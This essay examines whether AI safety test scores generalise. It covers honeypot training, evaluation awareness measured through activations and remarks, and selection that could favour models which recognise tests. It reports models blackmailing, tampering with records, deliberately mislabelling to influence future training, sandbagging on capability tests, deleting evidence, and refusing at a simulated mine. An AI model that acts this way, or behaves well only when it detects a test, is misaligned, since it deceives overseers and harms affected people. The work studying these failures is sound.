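Practising for a test is sometimes useful learning rather than gaming. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, describe the argument that aligning lessons with a test can be good for pupils if the test is rigorous and its tasks resemble real-world tasks. For example, a learner driver who practises on public roads for a driving test is also learning to drive on them.

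The same argument applies to some AI systems. If a company wants a model to send each customer email to one of four departments, the model's real job is choosing from a list, and practice with multiple-choice questions may well help. An agent in *GDPevo* that has learned one company's rules for blocking suppliers is a better agent for that company. It would be strange to subtract that improvement from its score just because the rules are useless elsewhere.

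Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend practice by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do so instead of forbidding it. Equal practice likewise makes comparisons between models fairer. But even if every runner had trained at altitude, the results would not necessarily show who would win at sea level. Giving every model the same practice makes them similarly familiar with the format, but that familiarity still affects their scores.

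Therefore, the less a model's real use shares the test's format, the more a format-specific gain overstates its improvement. Suppose practice raises a model's test score by 10 points, a tenth of its real work has the same format, and the practice doesn't affect the rest. Its average performance at work improves by 1 point, so the test overstates the improvement by 9 points. The overstatement is larger if the practice makes the model worse at other tasks, as it sometimes did in *GDPevo*.

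If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, the newer models' lead on it was mostly an error, because people who ask a model about a drug interaction don't usually supply four possible answers. But the newer models may also have learned to recognise what a question requires, which helps with almost any request. The scoring method that never lists the options could miss that improvement, because it doesn't require the model to respond to a request.

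The condition is harder to apply to a safety test like the blackmail scenario. A company can count how many of its emails need sorting, but nobody has a representative record of the rare situations in which an agent might blackmail someone. Still, if a model has learned to behave well mainly when the test forces it to choose between failure and harm, we should expect much of its improvement to disappear in real use.

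## Safety training on scenarios built like the test

In its work on the blackmail problem, Anthropic ran an experiment much like the one in Koretz's school district. It trained models on thousands of new scenarios built like the blackmail test, then scored the models on the honeypots and on a wider assessment that had little in common with the training material. The results are about the most direct evidence available on whether gains within a safety-test family extend beyond it.

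### Practice on new honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues started most of their honeypot training experiments from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three honeypot families. They had Claude write new scenarios that give an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to advance it. In one, an agent assesses damage to fishing boats, and its operators are about to test it against a rival system called NeptunAI. The winner will handle every repair in the region. Staff complain that NeptunAI's quick checks miss serious faults, and in their emails they suggest sabotaging the rival system through its diagnostic interface.

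The researchers sampled the model's responses to such scenarios and used another model to discard those in which the agent gave in to the temptation. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Training on these transcripts only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, even though every one showed an agent resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test.

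The next attempt kept the scenarios but changed the responses. While the model wrote them, the researchers added a passage to the system prompt that told it, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work within society's rules. They deleted this passage before training. The agents in the new transcripts still declined to misbehave but spent more of their answers explaining why. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

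The small first drop is a reason not to assume that training on a scenario family always raises the score on it. Training only on examples of good conduct changed the model's behavior surprisingly little, even in nearly identical situations.

### No gain on the wider assessment

Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment. One model acts as an auditor and puts the tested model through many simulated situations, and a model then scores the transcripts. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,800 investigations per model. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the assessment. The models trained on honeypots did not improve on it, even though they had almost stopped misbehaving on the honeypot tests. A model with a different kind of training did better, so improvement was possible.

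Fresh honeypots would not have revealed the problem. The training set contained only newly written scenarios, and Sonnet 4 predates the published blackmail story. The model had therefore never seen the items on which it scored 1%, and another batch from the same families would presumably have given about 1% again.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar role, such as running a company's email account, the model seems to fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. If this is right, training on honeypots fills only one gap, so we shouldn't expect much improvement elsewhere.

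Another possible explanation is that the assessment covers different behaviours, such as cooperating with a user's harmful request. A model could become reliably unwilling to blackmail anyone, in tests and in real inboxes, without becoming any better at refusing such requests. The blackmail score would then be an accurate measure of blackmail but not of the other behaviours. Telling these explanations apart would require opportunities for blackmail that look nothing like a honeypot. But Kutasov and colleagues treat the blackmail test as a sign of a much broader failure, so a narrow fix is inadequate for their purpose under either explanation.

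Their main worry is that the extra training makes the problem harder to detect. Before it, Anthropic could tell from the 22% rate on the test that something was wrong with the model. Afterwards, the rate on the same test would have been about 1%, even though the wider problem remained. A developer that does this is arguably worse off than one that does nothing, because it has removed the warning and may release the model with more confidence.

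### Training on advice to people

The researchers therefore looked for training data that differed from the test, so that a good honeypot score would be evidence of generalisation. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the analysts. Claude declines to pick a new threshold for automated action and says operations teams and executives should be involved in the decision. It also suggests ways to speed up approvals. The conversation contains no rival AI, threatened shutdown or compromising email.

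Training on 3 million tokens of this data lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the wider assessment. Two models can therefore have the same honeypot score, about 1%, and behave differently elsewhere. To predict the difference, a developer would need to know how each model was trained or test them another way.

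Some of the advice transcripts' advantage on the wider assessment may come from better responses rather than from the change of scenario. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, while the honeypot transcripts came from a different process. Without this rewriting, the honeypot rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Rewriting both kinds of transcript in the same way would help to separate the two effects.

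The advice data was not fully independent of the test either. The researchers began by giving the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared datasets by honeypot score, so those scores may favour the dataset they preferred. This would not explain that dataset's better result on the wider assessment.

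Training material even less like the test also helped. In a separate set of experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better after such training continued to do so throughout later reinforcement learning. When the researchers added unnecessary tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises, the models improved faster on the honeypots. None of this material was about blackmail, so these gains are unlikely to come from skill at the blackmail plot.

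### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's release, reports that Anthropic replaced the honeypots in training with chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. It argues that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots if they also use them as tests.

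The two models did about equally well on blackmail but differed elsewhere, as we would expect from family-level overfitting. But this is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4, because Opus 4.5 is a larger and later model, and Anthropic had also improved its other training data and rewards. According to the commentary, removing the honeypots may also not have been the only change meant to reduce evaluation awareness.

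The comparison also relies on Anthropic's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early version of Opus 4.5 and compared it with Sonnet 4.5. It found no research sabotage by either model, so its test did not reproduce the difference. However, the test covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and it can't show which model is better when both score zero.

Sonnet 4.5 is also better evidence about direct training than about selection, which has a weaker effect. The honeypot experiments show that a family-specific advantage can be large, but they probably overstate the advantage that one round of selection would produce. Many rounds of choosing data and methods by honeypot score could produce an advantage closer to that size.

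Anthropic later acknowledged the general problem in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It expected evaluations that closely resemble the training environments to be somewhat worse at predicting behaviour in new circumstances. The company judged that generating new test scenarios for each run had largely reduced this risk. It had also kept the test scenarios out of training and used no training data for the highest-stakes sabotage behaviours.

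The last of these measures seems more important than the first, because Sonnet 4 did well on new scenarios without improving more widely. Anthropic's testers could also change their prompts in response to surprising behaviour, which may help if it leads them to a different plot.

### Perfect scores without honeypot training

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation that Claude Opus 4 often failed. The later models were not trained on synthetic honeypots. If the good scores had come only from training on similar scenarios, blackmail should have returned when that training stopped. This is a strong reason not to treat every perfect score as overfitting to the scenario family.

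Experiments on the models' internal activity support this. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the activity associated with recognising an evaluation raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that similar suppression had little effect on misbehaviour in Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and Opus 4.5 seems to have depended on this less. Even 7% is far below the rates for Opus 4, but the suppression was incomplete, since Opus 4.5 still sometimes said that it was being tested. Haiku 4.5's score is harder to interpret because the model had honeypot training and mentioned being tested more often than the other two.

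The pretraining data for the later models may also include accounts of the blackmail test. The test received wide coverage from mid-2025, and articles about it usually make clear that the AI behaved badly. A model pretrained on those articles would have learned both the plot and the right response. Changing the engineer's name or moving the story to a hospital might not be enough to make the scenario unfamiliar. This kind of leak affects the whole scenario family, and it could happen even if the developer never used a honeypot to train or select a model.

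Anthropic also compared internal features, patterns of activity that it had matched to particular topics, between an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 and the final model. A feature for storytelling prose had the second-largest increase of any feature on the tests of blackmail and of framing someone for a crime, and the eighth-largest on research sabotage. Anthropic calls the significance unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly have regarded these scenarios as low-stakes stories or role play. If so, its perfect score would partly measure how it behaves in stories.

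It therefore seems likely that the later models did improve generally, but the blackmail score alone can't show by how much.

### Other scenarios in summer 2026

If the perfect scores reflect better judgement, they should be accompanied by good behaviour in other plots. Besides the plots about the laboratory experiment and the founder's suspicious payment, Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in two other situations:

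- An agent learns that its laboratory is publishing a misleading safety result, and its managers tell it to drop the matter.
- A model has to label whether another AI followed its instructions, and learns that an honest label would help train future models not to refuse.

The table shows some of the results. The first four columns give the number of runs out of 20, and the last gives the percentage of wrong labels in 90 attempts.

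| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised intervention | Tampering with records | Leaking information | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 11.1% |
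| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |

The first column is encouraging for Anthropic. None of the five Claude models secretly sabotaged the experiment in 100 total runs, even though the researchers developed the scenario partly by searching for failures in Opus 4.5. The models' refusal to sabotage research may therefore extend to a plot that was not in the original honeypots. The Claude models often blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

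Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on blackmail but tampered with the founder's records in 8 of 20 runs. In the labelling task, the correct label was "non-compliant" because the tested AI had clearly refused its instructions, but most of the Claude models' labels were wrong. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that a wrong label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The models evidently chose labels partly for their effect on future training. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, but some then often declined to give a label.

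These failures do not show that Anthropic had overfitted its models to the blackmail test. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, which they could probably do with any model. They also chose the labelling transcripts from cases that Claude models tend to find morally important, so the low error rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini may not hold for other topics. The counts are also imprecise because each model had only 20 runs. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of showing no failures.

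The failures also differ in kind from blackmail. An agent that removes a line from a founder's accounts is too obedient, while a model that gives a wrong label to protect other models' refusals overrides its instructions for ethical reasons. Training on ethical reasoning may make the second kind of failure more likely, though Lynch and colleagues did not test this. At the least, a model's perfect score in one honeypot family is a poor guide to its failure rate in another, even within the same genre.

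### Training on beneficial traits at OpenAI

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI measured transfer across a much larger set of tests in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations designed to exercise 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants brighter lights on a fleet of robots before a VIP visit, and a good response avoids a risky update to the whole fleet. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training.

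On new conversations from their own dataset, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, a gain of about 20 percentage points. The researchers also used 53 evaluations built independently of the dataset, some of them inside OpenAI. The trained model did better on 44 of these, with an average gain of 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three had a significant decline.

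Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain on the researchers' own kind of test was 20 points. The evaluations use different scales, and some scores had less room to rise, so these figures do not directly measure how much of the gain was specific to a scenario family. Still, a developer who had tested only on fresh conversations generated from the original dataset would have expected a much larger improvement in real use than the other tests suggest.

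A second experiment gives stronger evidence of transfer. The researchers trained a model only on health conversations and tested it on 19 evaluations outside health. It did better on 17 of them, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Learning specific to one scenario family can't easily explain why training on health conversations would reduce cheating on programming tasks.

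Both companies' results suggest that the scenarios matter less than what the model learns to do in them. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Anthropic's advice data also produced a poor result before Claude rewrote the responses.

Some of the improvement may come from greater caution, since refusing more often can help a model pass a honeypot without better judgement. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But counting only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

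Jagadeesh and colleagues question how much their tests differ from the training data. Tests of deception and of cheating in code may both depend on a general tendency to be honest, which the researchers regard as part of their hypothesis. It would be good news if that tendency also governs behaviour in real use, and in the variance model, it would belong to T. If the tests instead share a staged quality that the model can detect, part of the gain would belong to the genre. The smaller gains on real users' data are consistent with both effects contributing.

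### Stories about good and bad AIs

An earlier OpenAI paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found much less transfer. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. In this stage, the researchers trained one model on 230,000 synthetic documents in which AIs face a choice and act well, and another on the same number in which AIs act badly. A third model skipped midtraining. All three then received training in reasoning but no safety training.

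On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the model that had read about good AIs did best and the model that had read about bad AIs did worst. The difference was smaller on questions derived from an AI safety textbook, and it mostly disappeared in a varied set of chat tests. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. Someone who wrote thousands of new multiple-choice questions would have kept finding an advantage that had little bearing on how the models acted.

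This is compatible with Anthropic's success with documents and stories, because the experiments differed. Anthropic used documents that explain its constitution and, in some experiments, gave its models safety training afterwards. OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios and a model about the size of its o4-mini, and suggests that different or more material might work better.

Blackmail was a partial exception to the weak transfer. On an adapted version of the blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both did substantially better than the model trained on neither set. It seems unlikely that a model would learn good values from hundreds of thousands of accounts of AIs behaving badly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the models, and acknowledges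 that it did not check whether they had also made the models better at recognising a test.

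## How models recognise a test

OpenAI's doubt about whether its documents had made models better at recognising a test is common. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a honeypot suite from its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. The suite covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had behaved almost perfectly, but in all three it had often said that it might be in a test.

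The suite contained many prompts, but they were similar variants of three core scenarios. Anthropic therefore expected the model to recognise the other variants too, even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. A good score could no longer show that a model would behave well, but a bad score would still have been worrying, because a model that blackmails people even when it suspects a test clearly has a problem.

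Another thousand variants would presumably not have helped, because the process that writes new items can repeat the cue that revealed the first ones as tests. A generator that gives companies implausible names in a blackmail scenario will also do so in a murder scenario.

### Four links from cue to behaviour

A cue in the test items can affect a score if the model represents the cue, so that its internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, and then behaves differently. The model may say that it suspects a test, but it can change its behaviour without saying so. It can also recognise a test and behave as usual, so showing that the cue is present, that the model represents it, or that the model mentions a test doesn't establish that its behaviour changed.

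Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises half of the runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 2%, but the model would still misbehave 20% of the time in situations without the cue it uses to recognise the test. If recognition didn't affect its behaviour, the measured rate would be 20% however often it recognised the test.

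### Cues in small models

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models whether a text came from an evaluation or from real use, and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations into categories by their main reason. "Format" covers features such as multiple-choice options, and "artificial content" covers details such as placeholder names. "Inference" means the model worked out from the context that someone was testing it, and "memory" means it recognised a known benchmark.

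| Model | Artificial content | Format | Memory | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Format and artificial content account for 90–96% of the stated reasons in the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and for 60–66% in the two largest. Inference and memory make up most of the rest.

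Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They also measured how much each word fragment in the prompt contributed to the classification in the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of fragments accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini, but only about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This supports the idea that the smallest models react to a few conspicuous words, while larger ones use more of the context.

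One pair of prompts in the study contains the same question, the probability of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. One version lists four lettered options, and the other comes from someone checking an exercise for a tutoring app. If a tester replaced hearts with spades, the first version would still have four lettered options. Most of the cues mentioned in the smallest models' responses are likewise part of how an item is written, so new items made from the same template keep them.

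A tester can remove some of these cues by rewriting the prompts. The researchers had a model rewrite 200 prompts to sound like everyday requests while keeping the technical content. This changed the classification from evaluation to real use in 48% of cases on average. It worked best on Phi-3 Mini (59.5%) and worst on Llama 3 8B (39%). The researchers call this a "behavioral flip", but they did not test whether the models also behaved differently.

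It is harder to stop a model from inferring that it is being tested by rewriting the test items, because a honeypot needs a temptation and a capable reader may guess why it is there. In one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model tells users what they want to hear, a simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion and then switched to the opposite one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that people don't change their minds this way and said it thought the user was testing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, most of the scenarios that prompted such remarks would also have looked suspicious to a human reader, so the model didn't need unusual skill to detect them. Many less obvious scenarios never prompted a remark.

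### What models represent

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters for signs that they recognise tests. They used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a request from a real user and once as part of an evaluation. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on one prompt from those on the other, then averaged the differences. The average is a direction in activation space, and the position of a new prompt's activations along it indicates how strongly the model represents that prompt as a test.

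The researchers scored questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and real chat messages on how test-like they looked. At each model's best layer, a random MASK question scored higher than a random chat message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contain information that separates the two groups.

It is less clear that this information is about being tested. The benchmark questions also differ from the chats in topic, style and length, and picking the best layer makes the result look stronger. Heidari and colleagues think surface features are an unlikely explanation because the two prompts in each of the 16 pairs were closely matched. However, Noël found that a similar measurement depended heavily on the wording of the prompts.

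Anthropic compared the activity of internal features in an early post-training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their activity in the final model. On the honeypots, the features whose activity increased most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. On ordinary pretraining documents, feature activity hardly changed.

On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so its later remarks about being tested could not affect the measurement. But these scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so some of the increase may reflect familiarity with that scenario family. If so, the increase would be smaller on an unfamiliar plot.

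### What models say

Developers can count a model's remarks about testing more easily than they can inspect its activations, but the count is a poor measure of how well the model recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where the model was due for replacement. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, without prompting, being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test or real, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier models. It seems to have been much more likely to mention a suspicion, but not much better at detecting tests.

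Heidari and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in six models, which distinguished benchmark questions from chats internally but rarely mentioned it. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The models were hardly more likely to mention being tested on the questions that looked most test-like internally. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and, for most of them, no better than for a random direction. However, this analysis used only questions from the honesty benchmark. If those questions all looked about equally test-like, the correlation would be low even if representation and speech were closely connected.

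The researchers also pushed the activations towards the test-like end while the models wrote. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average evaluation awareness in responses by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and by about 0.7 and 0.2 for two Olmo models. The effect on a fourth model was irregular, and strong pushes sometimes produced empty or garbled responses. The internal direction can therefore affect what a model writes, but the researchers did not measure whether the models became more honest or better behaved.

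Because models often recognise a test without saying so, a developer can't correct the score by discarding the runs in which the model mentions one. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognises the test in 90 of 100 runs and mentions it in 45 of them. After the developer discards those 45, 55 runs remain: 45 in which the model recognised the test silently and 10 in which it didn't recognise it. The model misbehaves only in 2 of these 10, so the corrected rate is 2 in 55, or 3.6%. That is higher than the original 2%, but still far below the 20% rate in runs where the model didn't recognise the test.

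### What happens when developers suppress recognition

Models that say they are in a test rarely then do something harmful. Apollo Research found that, in at least some cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest in runs where its reasoning showed high evaluation awareness. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained why the model did so well on its deception tests. But the association alone doesn't show that recognising a test improves behaviour, because a model that reads a scenario carefully may be more likely both to notice the trap and to think of the people it could hurt.

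Anthropic's researchers therefore chose 14 internal directions related to testing, fiction or fake content, suppressed them one at a time, and reran several honeypots. The table gives the highest rate of misaligned actions on each honeypot across these runs.

| Test | Runs mentioning a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Highest rate with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
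| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing ten random features at the same strength on the synthetic honeypots produced no misaligned actions, so the increase is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an agent that had been passing its company's proprietary techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. However, it also stopped reasoning about the deletion, so the intervention may instead have impaired its judgement.

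The results do not support the suspicion that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised the tests. In the research-sabotage test, it mentioned a test in every run, yet suppressing that recognition raised its rate of misbehaviour to only a few percent, far below Sonnet 4's. How much a model talks about testing is evidently a poor guide to how much its behaviour depends on recognising a test.

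These figures understate the effect of recognition if the suppression is incomplete, and overstate it if the chosen directions also carry some of the model's ethical reasoning. Anthropic considers the second problem less likely, because none of the directions seemed to be about good or bad behaviour.

A model that recognises a test can behave differently without intending to deceive. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this recognition mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario, and did not reveal hidden goals. This is less alarming than a model scheming against its testers, but the test would still overstate how well the model behaves, because real situations may not provide the reminder.

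Recognising a test could also lower a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately did worse when clues in the prompt suggested that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extends the suppression experiments to a biology knowledge test and to tests of deception and sycophancy.

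Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, shows why the four links need separate measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. Yet Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Not every tester would accept this reassurance. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. This seems reasonable for an evaluator that can observe only the model's behaviour, because it can't tell whether a good score is right when such remarks are frequent. A developer with access to the model's activations can investigate further, though its conclusion depends on imperfect interventions.

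### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

Even a cue that changes behaviour doesn't always invalidate a test. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes between a task and its environment, and whether a cue invalidates the test can depend on which of the two it comes from. Suppose the example model becomes suspicious whenever its task is to approve a very large payment without supervision. If such payments also come up in real use, the model will suspect a test in 90% of those cases too and misbehave in 2%, as it did in the test. If its suspicion instead comes from an implausible company name, which is part of the environment, the suspicion will disappear in a real company and the rate of misbehaviour will rise to 20%.

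Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicions would probably persist in real use. In one scenario, it cited its role as an autonomous agent and its permission to edit configuration files as reasons for suspicion. Anthropic points out that both are fairly common in the model's real work. In another, the model ran equipment at a simulated mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo and cited the mixture of English and French as a sign of a test, though a real mine there could easily use both languages.

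Suspicion that carries over to real use can also do harm. The simulated mine's operators were letting toxic runoff reach three villages' water supply, and the model treated the situation as a test and declined to take part. At a real mine, declining could leave the contamination unreported. Anthropic still thinks it is safer for a model to question an outlandish situation than to play along with harmful actions, and expects such refusals to be rare in deployment.

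The distinction is harder to apply to blackmail. Anthropic's original scenario is suspicious because one inbox happens to reveal both that the agent will be replaced and that the engineer is having an affair. This coincidence is part of the plot, so the suspicion comes from the task. But such suspicion is harmless only if real use contains the same task, and real inboxes rarely contain such a coincidence.

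Environmental cues are easier to reduce, because testers can change them without changing what they want to measure. Anthropic added a filter to its automated assessment that rejects implausible messages from the auditor model. Without the filter, Sonnet 4.5's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher. Haiku 4.5 still showed clear awareness in 9% of 830 filtered transcripts. Generating more scenarios with the same tools would keep whatever cues the filter missed, but testers can reduce them further by building scenarios from real traffic.

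### Defeat devices

In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device. Testing another car of the same model would not have exposed it, because the test procedure would have been just as recognisable.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. An AI developer could end up with something similar by accident, simply by keeping the models that score best. Consider two candidates:

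- Model A recognises half of the test runs and misbehaves in 4% of those it doesn't recognise.
- Model B recognises 90% of the runs and misbehaves in 20% of those it doesn't recognise.

If neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test, both score 2%. If B recognised tests slightly more often, it would score better than A, although it is five times as likely to misbehave when the cue is absent. Fresh items containing the same cue would give the same result. If the developer then reused B's training methods for the next generation, the tendency to recognise tests could accumulate, as the family component F does in the variance model.

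The argument holds only if candidates differ in how readily they recognise tests and recognition improves their scores. The evidence that recognition improves scores is mixed. Suppressing it raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from 0% to 8–9% on one set of honeypots but made no difference on the financial-crimes test. Selection would therefore favour recognition on some tests and hardly at all on others.

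### Evidence from training checkpoints

Several results show a single model recognising tests more often as it trains. As training progressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned being tested, and its internal features related to fake or fictional content became more active. Anthropic doesn't fully understand why, but expects the increase is connected to its harmlessness training, which had expanded to cover behaviours similar to those in the tests. The model made similar remarks in training environments about high-stakes dilemmas for agents. Training that rewards a model for resisting staged temptations may also reinforce the suspicion of being tested that preceded the good behaviour.

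This would be an effect of direct training, which included synthetic honeypots, not of selection between generations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of safety papers, describes a similar effect. It reports that a method for training reasoning models not to scheme substantially reduced scheming, but that part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness.

Anthropic found that interventions to suppress test recognition increased misbehaviour more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, and in some cases pushed the snapshot above Sonnet 4's rate. If training had mainly taught the model to recognise tests, its good behaviour should have depended more on recognition at the end than earlier on. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that the model also improved in other ways. However, the same interventions almost completely stopped the earlier snapshot's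 remarks about testing. If the final model's representations were stronger, the interventions may have left more of its recognition intact, making it look less dependent on recognition than it was.

Test recognition can also grow in models not known to have had honeypot training. Heidari and colleagues compared successive stages of the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The models could already partly distinguish test questions from chats after pretraining, before they were trained to act as assistants. They got better at it after fine-tuning on example responses, and then the improvement levelled off.

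Remarks about testing also became more common after this fine-tuning. In the larger Olmo model, the share of responses with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, and it reached 6.1% in the version trained to reason. In the smaller model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, then ended at 3.2%. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous, but ordinary training to follow instructions seems enough to strengthen recognition somewhat.

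### Selection or general ability

Recognition may therefore grow simply because models are becoming more capable. A model that understands emails better will also notice more easily that an inbox is too convenient to be real. The shift from format to context in Singh and Chaudhary's models fits this explanation, and Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognition increased with model size. If general ability is the main cause, recognition would keep growing even if developers never selected models by their safety scores.

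General ability does not explain well how often models mention being tested, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, but Anthropic found that it mentioned being tested somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it far more often than its predecessors but was no better at detecting tests when asked. Training seems to strongly influence whether a model mentions being tested, while its ability to detect a test may depend more on general competence.

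If Anthropic has kept synthetic honeypots out of training since Opus 4.5, the high rate for Sonnet 5 also needs an explanation other than honeypot training. Possible explanations include better general understanding, selection by safety scores over several generations, and more discussion of AI evaluations in the training data. A developer could test for selection by comparing the models it kept with those it rejected. If the kept models recognised tests more readily in each generation, selection would be a likely cause. None of these studies makes that comparison.

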